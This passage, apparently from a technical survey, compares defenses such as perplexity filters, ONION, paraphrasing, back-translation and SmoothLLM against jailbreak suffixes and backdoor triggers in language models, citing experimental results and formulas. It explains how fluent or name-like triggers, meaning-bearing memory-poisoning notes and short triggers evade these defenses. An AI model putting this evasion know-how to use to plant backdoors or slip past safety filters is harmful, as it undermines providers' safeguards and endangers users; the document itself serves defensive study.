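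Prompt length helped Alon and Kamfonas separate suffix attacks from innocent prompts with huge perplexities. A suffix prompt is fairly long because it contains a complete request followed by the suffix, whereas the innocent prompts tended to be very short. Their classifier, trained on perplexity and token count together, caught 355 of the 359 real suffix attacks in the test set. The F2 score, which counts both missed attacks and false alarms but gives more weight to missed attacks, rose from 87.2% with the single threshold to 94.2% with the classifier. When they left out jailbreaks written by people, it rose from 91.6% to 99.1%.

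There is no reason to expect the same gain against backdoors. Length helps here because of how this one attack builds its prompts. A trigger of a word or two barely changes a prompt's length, and in the worked example it barely changes the perplexity either, so both of the classifier's features would look normal. Alon and Kamfonas did not test the classifier on triggers.

### Better searches and readable jailbreaks

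The 2023 results may have arisen because perplexity filters are hard to evade, or because the search algorithm of the time was bad at producing plausible text. Later work favors the second explanation. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* adapted newer attacks to a filter that estimates each token's probability from counts of short token sequences in a large body of text, without using a neural network. The adapted attacks still found working jailbreaks.

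Other attacks use fluent text from the start, so a perplexity filter has little to detect. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) searches for jailbreak templates, which are reusable passages that surround a harmful request, and allows only changes that fit the surrounding prose. It found jailbreaks at rates of 76% to 100% on five models whose internal signals guided the search. The templates also worked on models not used in the search, with an average attack success rate of 69.6% on open-weight models and 44.1% on six proprietary ones.

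Xu and colleagues measured those rates without an input filter, so the rates aren't a direct test of evasion. But they suggest that the trade-off in the weighted-loss experiment was specific to one search method. The 2023 search lost most of its effectiveness when it had to produce plausible text, while a 2026 search that produces plausible text throughout can still find jailbreaks for most requests. People who write jailbreaks by hand don't face this trade-off, which is why Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all of theirs.

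In 2026, a perplexity filter should still stop the original kind of gibberish suffix, including copies that people reuse without running their own search. It offers much less protection against an attacker who prepares for it.

### Deleting planted words

Qi and colleagues first tested ONION in 2020 on classifiers for sentiment, offensive language and news topics. They backdoored the classifiers using five attacks that inserted words or sentences. On average, ONION lowered the ASR by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point. On a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT, it reduced the ASR of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 38%. With a whole inserted sentence as the trigger, the ASR fell only to 76%.

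ONION also deleted many words unrelated to the attack. In the rare-word test, it removed an average of 0.76 trigger words and 0.57 ordinary words from each triggered sentence, and 0.63 ordinary words from each clean one. It deleted both the trigger "mn" and the word "screen" from a review that mentioned an actor's "jump from little screen to big", but the classifier still correctly labeled the review as negative.

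Mistakenly removing words would harm a chat model more than a sentiment classifier. Most of the words that ONION removed by mistake were rare, and the rare word in a question to a chatbot is often the name of the drug, place or person the user is asking about. Sentiment accuracy is a poor measure of this damage, because a sentence can lose the name of its subject and still express the same sentiment.

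Early work showed limits on the triggers ONION could handle. *RAP* found that it worked satisfactorily against rare words but failed when the trigger was a natural sentence, because adding such a sentence hardly changed the perplexity. In *BadPre* (2021), ONION removed a single trigger word precisely enough to restore the model's normal accuracy. With two trigger words side by side, it usually removed only one, and most of the attacks still worked. The worked example gives both trigger tokens the same high score, so it would not have predicted this. In a real model, the first odd word can change the probability of the second, which may then seem less out of place.

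*Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) found the same weakness outside classification, in models that turn one text into another. Its attack preserved the sentence's grammatical structure, and ONION missed far more attacked inputs than it caught.

### ONION's results on chat models

Yi and colleagues tested ONION as a detector of backdoor unalignment, using it as a baseline for their own method. They scored each prompt by its most suspicious word. The attacked prompts were harmful requests from AdvBench or MaliciousInstruct with a trigger added, and the clean prompts were a mix of ordinary conversation and the same kind of harmful requests without a trigger. The first three rows of the table below cover models backdoored through fine-tuning, and the last row covers five models that other researchers had backdoored through reinforcement learning from human feedback. All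 figures are percentages, and TPR is at 5% FPR.

| Trigger | AdvBench AUROC | AdvBench TPR | MaliciousInstruct AUROC | MaliciousInstruct TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 67.0 | 4.0 | 43.1 | 0.0 |
| Three-word phrase | 93.3 | 62.0 | 96.7 | 87.0 |
| Long trigger | 95.2 | 71.0 | 95.5 | 60.0 |
| Five RLHF triggers | 66.0 to 99.5 | 9.0 to 100.0 | 59.7 to 98.5 | 5.0 to 96.0 |

The figures in the first three rows are identical for Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo because ONION scores the prompt with GPT-2 and does not use the model under attack. The same prompts therefore get the same scores whichever model is attacked, so the matching figures do not independently confirm the result.

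The phrase is the mock Latin "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", which is close to an ideal target for ONION. GPT-2 splits each invented name into several improbable tokens, and ONION deletes whole words, so a single deletion removes all of a name's tokens.

With the one-word trigger on MaliciousInstruct, the AUROC is below 50%, so a triggered prompt usually scored lower than a clean one. Much the same happened with the rare name in the worked example. The detector picks out the prompt with the most surprising word, and if the trigger is only mildly unusual, an ordinary prompt can easily contain a stranger word. The surrounding text also matters, since the same trigger word gave an AUROC of 67.0% in one collection and 43.1% in the other.

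Yi and colleagues also tested a trigger that is a grammatical template and adds no particular word. ONION reached an AUROC of 75.8%, higher than its score against the single-word trigger. With no trigger word to find, it may have been detecting awkward phrasing that the template forced on the requests. The paper reports only the AUROC for this test, so it's unclear how many attacks ONION would catch at an acceptable false alarm rate.

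These averages also depend heavily on which triggers a researcher includes. Over the three fine-tuned triggers on AdvBench, ONION's mean TPR is 45.7%. Replacing the one-word trigger with another mock-Latin phrase would raise it to about 65% with no change to the defense.

### Triggers chosen to read well

None of the triggers in the table's first three rows needed to be as conspicuous as the mock Latin. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ONION against triggers they chose for fluency. Their models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each trigger was an ordinary phrase placed before the instruction, such as "From the robot's perspective," and it made the robot fail in a particular way, such as closing its gripper too early.

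The trigger phrases barely affected perplexity. Clean instructions averaged between 22 and 42, depending on the task set, and triggered ones between 24 and 48. The average negative log-probability per token never rose by more than 0.24, and on two of the four task sets one of the triggers lowered it. The backdoor still worked with these fluent phrases, and on one of the two robot models the planted failures occurred in 87% to 99% of triggered trials.

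Liu and colleagues then ran ONION on 37 clean instructions and 148 triggered ones, and counted how many triggers and how many clean instructions it altered.

| Deletion threshold | Triggered prompts that lost any trigger word | Clean prompts altered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 48.6% |
| 0 (the default) | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| −5 | 56.8% | 94.6% |

At the default setting, a clean instruction was almost thirty times as likely to lose a word as a trigger was. No setting between −5 and 5 removed a whole trigger from any prompt. Qi and colleagues allowed only positive thresholds, so the negative settings gave ONION extra chances to remove triggers. At −5, the filter deletes even words whose removal makes the sentence somewhat less fluent. It removed an average of 4.6 tokens from each triggered prompt, enough that some deletions would have hit the trigger by chance.

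The damage to clean text is much worse than in the original ONION tests, in which 71% of clean movie-review sentences lost no words. Robot instructions are short and formulaic, and each word in a short text has more influence on the average. The test is small, and it counts altered instructions rather than failed tasks, so some changes may have been harmless. Raising the threshold would alter fewer instructions. But no trigger lost a word at any threshold from 2 upward, and the filter still altered nearly half of the clean instructions at 5, so Liu and colleagues could not have found a useful setting.

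A more capable model did no better. Liu and colleagues gave each instruction separately to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and asked whether someone had maliciously modified it. The model labeled all 185 clean. It did not have the original instructions or any information about the attack, and an opening phrase like "Based on the task description," contains nothing suspicious.

### Why the suffix result does not carry over

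Jain and colleagues use a weighted loss to optimize the same twenty tokens both to make a fixed model comply and to have low perplexity under the filter. The filter works to the extent that these goals conflict, which depends on the model and the quality of the search.

A backdoor trigger gets its effect from training, not from its wording. Making the trigger more fluent therefore doesn't weaken the attack as long as the model can still learn the association, which the robot models evidently could. Better search algorithms gradually weakened perplexity filters as a defense against suffixes, but a backdoor attacker can choose a fluent trigger without them.

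One might object that a trigger must be rare, or ordinary users would set it off, and that a rare phrase ought to have a high perplexity. This confuses the probability of a whole phrase with the average probability of its tokens. If each of five tokens has a probability of one in twenty, the phrase has a perplexity of 20, the same as the plain request in the worked example. The probability of that exact phrase at that point in a text is

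$$\left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^5=\frac{1}{3{,}200{,}000}$$

Perplexity averages over tokens so that longer texts don't score worse than short ones, and as a result it doesn't detect the kind of rarity a backdoor attacker needs. A phrase can be fluent English that almost nobody would happen to type. Making the filter more sensitive doesn't help, because the triggered prompt's perplexity falls in the middle of the range for clean prompts.

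ONION's good results against mock-Latin triggers are still useful to a defender, because many published backdoors use nonsense triggers and an attacker who doesn't expect a filter may well do the same. But a defender can't use those results to estimate a catch rate for backdoors in general, since the next trigger may read like ordinary English. A provider who sees no high-perplexity prompts has some evidence that nobody is sending gibberish suffixes, but almost none that the model is free of backdoors.

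## Does paraphrasing remove both?

Paraphrasing a prompt with another model can disable even a fluent trigger that passes a perplexity filter, because a backdoor usually responds to particular words rather than their general meaning, and paraphrasing can drop or change those words. In 2023 tests it removed nearly all the effect of gibberish suffixes, and it has since disabled most word and sentence triggers in text classifiers. It is much less reliable when the trigger is a style, a sentence structure or a name, because a rewrite that keeps the user's meaning may keep these too.

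### Rewriting to clean and rewriting to detect

The defender puts a second language model, the paraphraser, in front of the target model. The paraphraser is instructed to reword the user's prompt, and the target model receives only the reworded version. Jain and colleagues adapted the idea from image defenses in which a generative model encodes a picture and reconstructs it. They hoped that a paraphraser would preserve an ordinary request but fail to copy an adversarial string accurately enough for it to work.

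A defense can also rewrite the prompt by translating it into another language and back (back-translation) or by summarizing it. A summary may drop a trigger because the trigger adds nothing to the request.

In all these cases the defender can use the rewrite $R(x)$ to clean the prompt, so that the user gets the answer $f(R(x))$. Or the defender can run the target model on both versions and compare the answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, proposed such a comparison for translation and dialogue systems. If a small change in wording leaves the input's meaning alone but changes the output's meaning drastically, the change has probably disturbed a trigger. The detector flags the input when

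$$D\big(f(x),\,f(R(x))\big)>\tau$$

where $D$ is the distance in meaning between the two outputs and $\tau$ is a threshold tuned in advance. They based $D$ on BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token using the vectors that the language model BERT assigns to them.

With the detector, innocent users whose prompts pass can get the answer to their original wording, so a clumsy paraphrase does them no harm. Unlike cleaning, however, the detector requires the target model to process the original prompt, so a trigger in it activates the backdoor during the check. A chat service can withhold the resulting answer, but an agent that sends emails or runs code might already have acted on it.

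### What rewriting did to suffixes in 2023

Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) paraphrase harmful requests with suffixes attached, limiting each paraphrase to 100 tokens. The table gives the percentage of requests that each target model complied with.

| Target model | Request with suffix | Same prompt after paraphrasing | Request without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 5 | 5 |
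| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 33 | 31 |
| Alpaca-7B | 96 | 88 | 95 |

Paraphrasing removed almost all the compliance that the suffix had added on Vicuna and Guanaco. Guanaco still complied with a third of the paraphrased requests, but it complied with nearly a third of harmful requests even without the suffix (last column). On Alpaca, paraphrasing hardly reduced compliance because the suffix had added only one percentage point.

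Paraphrasing restores the refusals a target model already had, but it doesn't teach the model new ones. When ChatGPT paraphrased a prompt asking for a plan to hack into a secure network, it dropped the suffix and returned an equally harmful request for a strategy to breach a highly protected network. Vicuna refused the rewritten version because it had already been trained to refuse such requests.

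Alpaca's fall from 95% to 88% came instead from ChatGPT's refusals to paraphrase. ChatGPT sometimes recognized a request as harmful and returned an apology, so the request never reached Alpaca. An attacker therefore has to get past the safety training of two models. How much protection this adds depends on the paraphraser, and one that refuses too readily would also reject harmless questions that sound dangerous.

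Paraphrasing should usually work better against backdoor unalignment than it did with Alpaca, because a backdoored model has to refuse harmful requests that lack the trigger to pass a safety audit. If paraphrasing removes the trigger, the model should refuse the request.

Paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary prompts worse, lowering performance on AlpacaEval by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Some of this loss probably came from ChatGPT answering an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspected that the loss would be larger for prompts containing worked examples for the model to imitate.

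A current paraphraser would make fewer such mistakes, and the 100-token limit, which would ruin any prompt that included a long document, is unnecessary. Some losses are harder to avoid. When a user asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a sentence, a good paraphraser may correct it first and leave the chatbot with nothing to correct. Prompts that contain code, error messages or quotations also depend on their exact wording.

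### One rewriting defense, two kinds of attack

Jiang and colleagues tested their claim that rewriting can handle both adversarial inputs and backdoors. GPT-4o paraphrased, summarized and back-translated each input, and a classifier labeled all three versions. They used the majority label and suggested breaking ties with the summary's label. The classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, labeled film reviews as positive or negative and sorted news articles into four topics. The adversarial inputs were an older kind, in which a few typos or synonyms make an untampered classifier choose the wrong label. The tests did not include chat models or jailbreaks.

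Rewriting the altered reviews restored most of BERT's lost accuracy. BERT labeled 91.7% of clean reviews correctly but only 4.7% of those altered by TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms. Rewriting raised accuracy to 79.1%. Against DeepWordBug, which changes characters inside words, it raised accuracy from 15.5% to 89.5%. A rewriter can often recover the original word from a typo. But if the attacker has swapped a strong word for a milder synonym, the rewriter has only the milder word to work from, which may be why accuracy recovered less after TextFooler.

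The backdoor results vary more. The table gives attack success rates in percent, for BERT on the reviews and RoBERTa on the news articles.

| Trigger | Reviews, no defense | Reviews, rewritten | News, no defense | News, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100.0 | 12.3 | 98.9 | 9.4 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 2.2 |
| Poetic style | 78.7 | 23.5 | 92.1 | 50.2 |
| Sentence structure | 87.4 | 43.7 | 100.0 | 3.3 |

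Rewriting the input works better than deleting words one at a time when the backdoor trigger is an inserted sentence. On the reviews, the attack's success rate was 95.3% with ONION, which deletes individual words, and 13.7% with rewriting. A paraphraser or summarizer can discard or reword the whole sentence at once.

Some of the remaining successes are probably ordinary classification errors unrelated to the trigger. With only two labels, any review the classifier gets wrong receives the opposite label, which may be the one the attacker wanted. After rewriting, the classifiers with the word and sentence triggers mislabeled 7.6% and 5.4% of clean reviews, so ordinary errors could account for a good part of the remaining 12.3% and 13.7% attack success rates. For classifiers, as for the chat models, the attack success rate should be compared with the rate when there is no attack.

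Structure triggers were harder than style triggers to remove from reviews, but style triggers were harder to remove from news, where they still worked half the time. An attacker has to rewrite the entire text to impose either trigger, and in a short review this may make the original sentiment impossible to recover. That could explain part of the 43.7%, but not why the order reverses between datasets. A single figure for "paraphrasing against syntactic triggers" could be 43.7% or 3.3%, depending on the data and the classifier.

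The defender also knew in advance some of what to look for. The paraphrasing instruction tells GPT-4o to remove distinctive writing styles and complex syntactic structures, which two of the four triggers used. A defender may reasonably prepare for published attacks, but the results are weaker evidence about kinds of triggers that the instruction doesn't mention. The attackers did not adapt their attacks to the paraphrasing.

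Accuracy on clean text rose slightly for the reviews and fell by four to five points for the news. Jiang and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites, for defenders who can't send their users' text to an outside company. These models did almost as well as GPT-4o against the rare-word trigger on both datasets, but the poetic-style attack on the news still succeeded 64.6% of the time.

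The quality of the rewriter seems to matter. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (Gupta and Krishna, 2023) tested paraphrasing against the same rare word, "cf", in a BERT classifier for film reviews. The attack still succeeded 42.0% of the time, down from 100%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from 95.3% to 86.5%. The paraphraser predated GPT-4o, and the loss of accuracy suggests that it often changed the sentiment of a review. The success rate fell further on two other tasks, to 22.4% in judging whether one sentence follows from another and 22.1% in spam detection.

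Gupta and Krishna got better results by paraphrasing the training data instead of the test inputs. The attack succeeded less often on all three tasks (35.3%, 11.3% and 19.4%), and accuracy was higher. A developer who trains on data from strangers can paraphrase it to keep the model from learning the trigger. This defense doesn't apply to suffixes, which don't involve poisoned training data.

The vote has no obvious equivalent for a chat model, because the model's answers to the three rewrites have no labels to count. A defender would first have to sort them into refusals and compliance. Summarization also suits classifiers better than chat models. A two-line summary of a review is enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film, but a summary of a user's instructions may omit an important condition.

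### Comparing answers on chat models

Yi and colleagues tested rewriting as a way to detect triggers in prompts to chat models. They translated each prompt into German and back with Google Translate and measured how much the backdoored model's answer changed. If translation removes the trigger from a harmful request, the answer should change from compliance to refusal. The percentages in the table are averages over nine model-trigger combinations for the fine-tuned backdoors and over five models for the backdoors planted through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

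| Backdoor planted through | Harmful requests from | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | AdvBench | 87.3 | 48.7 |
| Fine-tuning | MaliciousInstruct | 90.1 | 38.1 |
| RLHF | AdvBench | 81.0 | 31.4 |
| RLHF | MaliciousInstruct | 95.6 | 76.0 |

Even in the best row, the detector missed about a quarter of the attacks at a tolerable false alarm rate. The averages also combine very different results. With one of the RLHF backdoors, the detector caught 22% of attacks built on AdvBench requests and all of those built on MaliciousInstruct, although the model and trigger were the same.

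Translation and word deletion catch different triggers. On the backdoored Llama model with AdvBench requests, translation caught 56% of prompts with the one-word trigger and 99% of those with the long trigger, while ONION, which deletes words, caught 4% and 71%. With the mock-Latin phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", translation caught 24% and ONION caught 62%. A translation system may take the phrase for a person's name and copy it into German and back unchanged. The model would then comply with both versions of the request, and the answers would match, so the defense would miss the trigger.

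Innocent prompts can also produce answers that don't match. Sun and colleagues noted that correct translations of a sentence all mean about the same thing, while a remark in a conversation can have many good replies with different meanings. They considered the before-and-after comparison suitable for translation, but for dialogue they proposed a more general test of how probable the input is given the output. For example, a chatbot asked twice to suggest names for a cat may give entirely different lists with no trigger involved. A borderline request could also be refused in one wording and answered in another.

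Jain and colleagues did not compare answers in this way, but their figures suggest that such a detector would catch suffixes on Vicuna, where paraphrasing caused a large change by turning nearly all the successful attacks into refusals. Alpaca mostly complied before and after paraphrasing, so its answers would have changed much less. The detector, like the cleaner, therefore needs a target model that refuses the bare request.

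### When a faithful rewrite keeps the trigger

*Hidden Killer* (Qi et al., 2021) introduced the syntactic trigger, a sentence structure that activates the backdoor, and tested back-translation as a defense against it. Translating a sentence into another language and back may change its structure, but it may also leave the structure intact. For example, "Sometimes the film works" becomes "Manchmal funktioniert der Film" in German, which naturally translates back to the original sentence, with the adverb still in front.

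Yi and colleagues used a sentence template, an adverbial phrase followed by a subject and a verb, as the trigger in a chat model. Their back-translation detector reached an AUROC of only 65.5%, compared with 75.8% for ONION. Translation need not change a sentence structure that both languages allow. Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove complex structures when paraphrasing, which may have helped in their tests on news articles.

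Other triggers survive paraphrasing because they are part of the text's meaning. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that save notes from their conversations in long-term memory. The attacker gets the agent to save a note that links a trigger phrase to harmful advice. When a later query contains the phrase, the agent retrieves the note and follows it. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used so far, but it also depends on a particular string.

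As a defense, Wang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each note before the agent stored it and each query before the agent searched its memory. They tried four paraphrasers.

| How the attack is written | ASR after paraphrasing |
|---|---|
| Trigger simply joined to the harmful advice | 0% to 4% |
| AgentPoison, an earlier attack that also appends its trigger | 0% |
| MINJA, an earlier attack made of reasoning in ordinary prose | 27% to 30% |
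| Trigger tied into the meaning of the note | 77% to 89% |

The attacks in the first and last rows used the same trigger, so the difference can't come from the string itself. A paraphraser can drop a phrase that is unrelated to the rest of a note, but dropping a phrase that names the note's subject would make the paraphrase wrong.

The two appended attacks succeeded 59% and 39% of the time under the loosest perplexity filter in the same study, so their failure under paraphrasing is probably due mostly to the rewriting. MINJA succeeded 36% of the time under that filter, and paraphrasing barely reduced this rate. MINJA has no special string for a paraphraser to break, and its reasoning still makes sense when reworded.

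Many memory systems summarize and reword conversations before storing them, though not for security. AgentPoison succeeded 72% of the time against a personal assistant that stored text verbatim, but only 2% of the time when the assistant used Mem0, which extracts and rewrites facts. Wang and colleagues found that such systems drop the trigger as irrelevant, reword it, or store it in a separate note from the harmful advice. Summarization therefore worked as a defense until someone designed an attack to withstand it.

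A better paraphraser won't necessarily remove a trigger that is part of the prompt's meaning. An accurate paraphrase keeps names, dates and amounts so that a question about one drug doesn't become a question about another. A defender could replace every name with a placeholder, but the target model couldn't say much about an unnamed drug. Improvements in paraphrasing since 2023 should therefore help more against triggers that are stray words than against triggers that are names.

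For some triggers, the attacker faces a trade-off between surviving paraphrasing and staying hidden. The models that Souly and colleagues backdoored mostly ignored near-misses of the trigger. This helps keep a backdoor secret, but a paraphraser might disable it by changing a single word. Training a model to respond to many rewordings would make the trigger harder to remove but easier to set off by accident. An uncommon name avoids the trade-off because users rarely type it and paraphrasers rarely change it.

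### Jailbreaks that work through their meaning

Some jailbreaks should survive paraphrasing for the same reason. An attacker may present a harmful request as a scene in a novel or claim a professional need for the answer. If the model complies because of that story, a faithful paraphrase will keep the story intact. Jain and colleagues tested only suffixes found by automated search, so the fall from 79% to 5% on Vicuna is no evidence about these jailbreaks. The nearest evidence here is MINJA, which also persuades through ordinary prose and whose success fell only slightly under paraphrasing, but it misleads an agent about facts and doesn't try to overcome a refusal.

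A summarizer might remove the fictional scene or professional reason from a prompt and leave only the bare request, which the model would refuse. But that context is essential when the user is an actual novelist or nurse, so a paraphraser that removes it to be safe will sometimes leave a legitimate user with an unexplained refusal.

When paraphrasing fails, the developer has different options against jailbreaks and backdoors. A jailbreak that works through its meaning has to put its story in the prompt, where people can read it. The developer can collect examples and train the model to refuse that kind of story in any wording. A name used as a backdoor trigger looks like any other name, so the developer cannot identify it from the prompt alone.

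### Attacking the paraphraser

The paraphraser is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it. Jain and colleagues showed that this is possible for someone who has the paraphraser's weights. Using the search algorithm that had struggled against their perplexity filter, they got a LLaMA-2-7B-chat paraphraser to output all ten tokens of an adversarial string instead of rewriting it. They expected the attack to be much harder when the paraphraser and its instructions are secret, and they left open whether a string found on one paraphraser would work on another. They demonstrated the attack on a single string and gave no success rate.

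An attacker who can get a paraphraser to copy a jailbreak suffix could presumably get it to copy a backdoor trigger too, because the copying doesn't depend on what the string later does to the target model. The trigger might even be easier to get through, since it can be shorter and more natural than a suffix.

Jailbreak suffixes found on one model sometimes work on others, so a suffix might also overcome the paraphraser's safety training. But a backdoor trigger should have no special effect on a separate, clean model, which can still refuse to reword the harmful request that comes with it. The defender loses this protection by using the suspect model as its own paraphraser or choosing a paraphraser trained on the same poisoned data.

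## Why do random perturbations expose the two threats in opposite ways?

If a defender randomly edits several copies of a prompt, the edits break a long jailbreak suffix in nearly every copy, so a model that complied with the original refuses most of the copies. The same edits usually miss a short backdoor trigger, so the payload keeps appearing. A defense against suffixes can therefore rely on the answer changing, while a defense against backdoors can treat an unchanged answer as a warning sign.

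### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM, Robey and colleagues' defense against jailbreak suffixes, relies on the suffixes being fragile. When the researchers randomly changed 10% of the characters in suffixes found by automated search, some kinds of edit lowered the attack success rate on two open chat models to below 1%. The search had fitted each suffix so closely to the model that a slightly different version usually had no effect.

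The defense makes $N$ copies of the prompt and edits $q$ percent of the characters in each. It can insert random characters, swap existing characters for random ones, or overwrite one continuous patch. The edits can fall anywhere, because the defender doesn't know whether the prompt has a suffix or where it is. The model answers every copy $Q_j$, and a judge $\mathrm{JB}$ scores each answer 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if not. The vote is

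$$V=\mathbb{I}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{JB}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_j)\big)>\gamma\right]$$

with $\gamma$ normally set to one half. SmoothLLM then returns a randomly chosen answer from the winning side. If the prompt had a suffix, that should be a refusal. If the prompt was harmless, the user gets an answer to a slightly garbled version of the question.

In the original tests, suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. When SmoothLLM swapped characters in more than six copies of each prompt, both rates fell below 1%. An attack that Robey and colleagues adapted to the defense did no better than the ordinary one. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, which writes jailbreaks in ordinary prose. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate 29-fold on GPT-3.5. The edits also hurt normal use. With 5% of characters edited and 20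 copies, Vicuna's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

Robey and colleagues also calculated how often the vote should succeed. They call a suffix $k$-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change and works whenever fewer change. Let the prompt have $m$ characters, of which $s$ belong to the suffix, and let the defense swap $M=\lfloor qm\rfloor$ of them for characters drawn from an alphabet of size $v$. If $H$ is the number of swaps that land in the suffix, then

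$$\Pr[H=i]=\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}$$

A random replacement matches the old character with probability $1/v$, so not every swap changes something. Let $C$ be the number of suffix characters that really change. The probability that one copy fails to jailbreak the model is

$$\alpha=\Pr[C\ge k]=\sum_{i\ge k}\Pr[H=i]\,\Pr[C\ge k\mid H=i]$$

where $C$, given $H=i$, follows a binomial distribution with $i$ trials and success probability $1-1/v$. The defense success probability is then the chance that at least half of the copies fail:

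$$\mathrm{DSP}=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

### Stability as a warning

Four years earlier, *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had used the opposite behavior to detect backdoor triggers in the inputs of image classifiers. The method superimposes various image patterns on an incoming picture and records the class the model predicts each time. Predictions for a clean picture should vary, because they depend on what the picture shows. If they hardly vary, something in the input is overriding the rest of it, which suggests a trigger. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended the approach to other inputs, including text.

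STRIP measures the variation as entropy. In its simplest form, if a share $p_c$ of the altered copies receives label $c$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

The entropy is 0 when all ten copies receive the same label and 1 bit when they split evenly between two labels. The detector flags an input when the entropy is too low.

*RAP* explains this stability by comparing backdoor training with adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its answer when someone perturbs the input. Backdoor training teaches the model to give the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present, whatever the surrounding text, so the trigger acts as the input and the surrounding text acts as the perturbation. *RAP* tests this by inserting the trigger "cf" into texts made of 200 random words. Two backdoored sentiment classifiers still gave the attacker's label more than 99.5% of the time.

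RAP itself uses a single word instead of many random edits. The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "not spam", and a rare word $\hat t$. The defender then adjusts the vector that represents this word in the model until adding the word noticeably lowers the model's confidence in the protected label on clean inputs, for instance by 0.1. The defense works if some threshold $\delta$ satisfies

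$$p(x_2+t)-p(x_2+t+\hat t)<\delta\le p(x_1)-p(x_1+\hat t)$$

where $x_1$ is a clean input, $x_2+t$ is an input with the trigger $t$, and $p$ is the model's confidence in the protected label. RAP flags an input if adding $\hat t$ lowers the confidence by less than $\delta$. This takes only two predictions per input, but the defender has to be able to change the model's word vectors, so someone who only has API access to the model can't use it.

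### Where the edits land

SmoothLLM damages the attack string, while STRIP and RAP mainly change the text or image around it, so their assumptions don't conflict. A suffix that works on many requests would also look stable, like a trigger, if only the request changed. If an edit hit a trigger that needs all its characters, the trigger would fail as a suffix does. Whether random edits break an attack depends partly on the attack string's length, because a longer string is more likely to be hit.

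The following example applies the formula of Robey and colleagues to a backdoor. It is a calculation, not an experiment. Take a prompt of 100 characters that includes a four-character trigger, and suppose that changing any one of the four disables the trigger ($k=1$). If SmoothLLM swaps 10% of the characters, the probability that all ten swaps miss the trigger is

$$\frac{\binom{96}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}\approx 0.65$$

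The attack therefore fails in only about 35% of the copies. With ten copies, the chance that at least five lead to a refusal is about 24%, so the attacker wins the vote roughly three times in four.

If a prompt has 200 characters, half of them in a suffix, and two changes are needed to disable the suffix ($k=2$), about ten of the twenty swaps should land in the suffix. The attack survives in only about one copy in 100,000, so the vote practically always ends in a refusal. These lengths are realistic, since the prompts Robey and colleagues used against Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix.

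Making more copies weakens the defense against the trigger, because the vote amplifies the more common outcome, which here is compliance. Doubling the copies from 10 to 20 lowers the defense's probability of success from 24% to about 11%.

Longer triggers are easier to break. In the 100-character prompt, the defender wins the vote once the trigger has about six characters. The mock-Latin phrase that Yi and colleagues used has 31 characters including spaces, and swapping 10% of the prompt's characters would leave it intact in fewer than 4% of copies. If one changed character is enough to disable such a phrase, SmoothLLM should work about as well against it as against a suffix. But the attacker chooses the trigger before training the model and can choose a short one.

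The defender could also set the vote threshold $\gamma$ to $(N-1)/N$, so that a single refusal among the copies makes the defense return a refusal. For the four-character trigger, this raises the defense success probability with ten copies from 24% to about 99%. Robey and colleagues tried this threshold in a variant of SmoothLLM that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. They report that it performed normally on ordinary prompts and remained about as robust as before. The robustness is hard to reconcile with their description, because the original prompt still contains the suffix. Against a backdoor, the defender should return one of the refusals instead, since answering the original prompt would activate the trigger.

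### A certificate that allows for exceptions

The $k$-unstable assumption is strict because it requires the jailbreak to fail every time at least $k$ characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna with suffixes and PAIR prompts. The ASR fell along an exponential curve as more characters changed, rather than dropping to zero at some number of changes, and some damaged attacks kept working.

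They therefore call a suffix $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if a copy with at least $k$ changed characters still jailbreaks the model with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that one copy breaks the attack then has the lower bound

$$\alpha\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[H\ge k]$$

where $H$ is again the number of swaps that land in the suffix. The formula for the vote stays the same. The defender can estimate $k$ and $\varepsilon$ from attacks on the model in question. For suffixes on Llama 2 with swapped characters, Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted the curve

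$$\mathrm{ASR}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

A defender who accepts a 5% chance that a damaged suffix still works needs $k=6$. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% of characters swapped, the paper recommends ten copies to stop the attack at least 95% of the time. Two copies would be enough by its formula, because each breaks the attack more than 90% of the time and a tie counts as a refusal.

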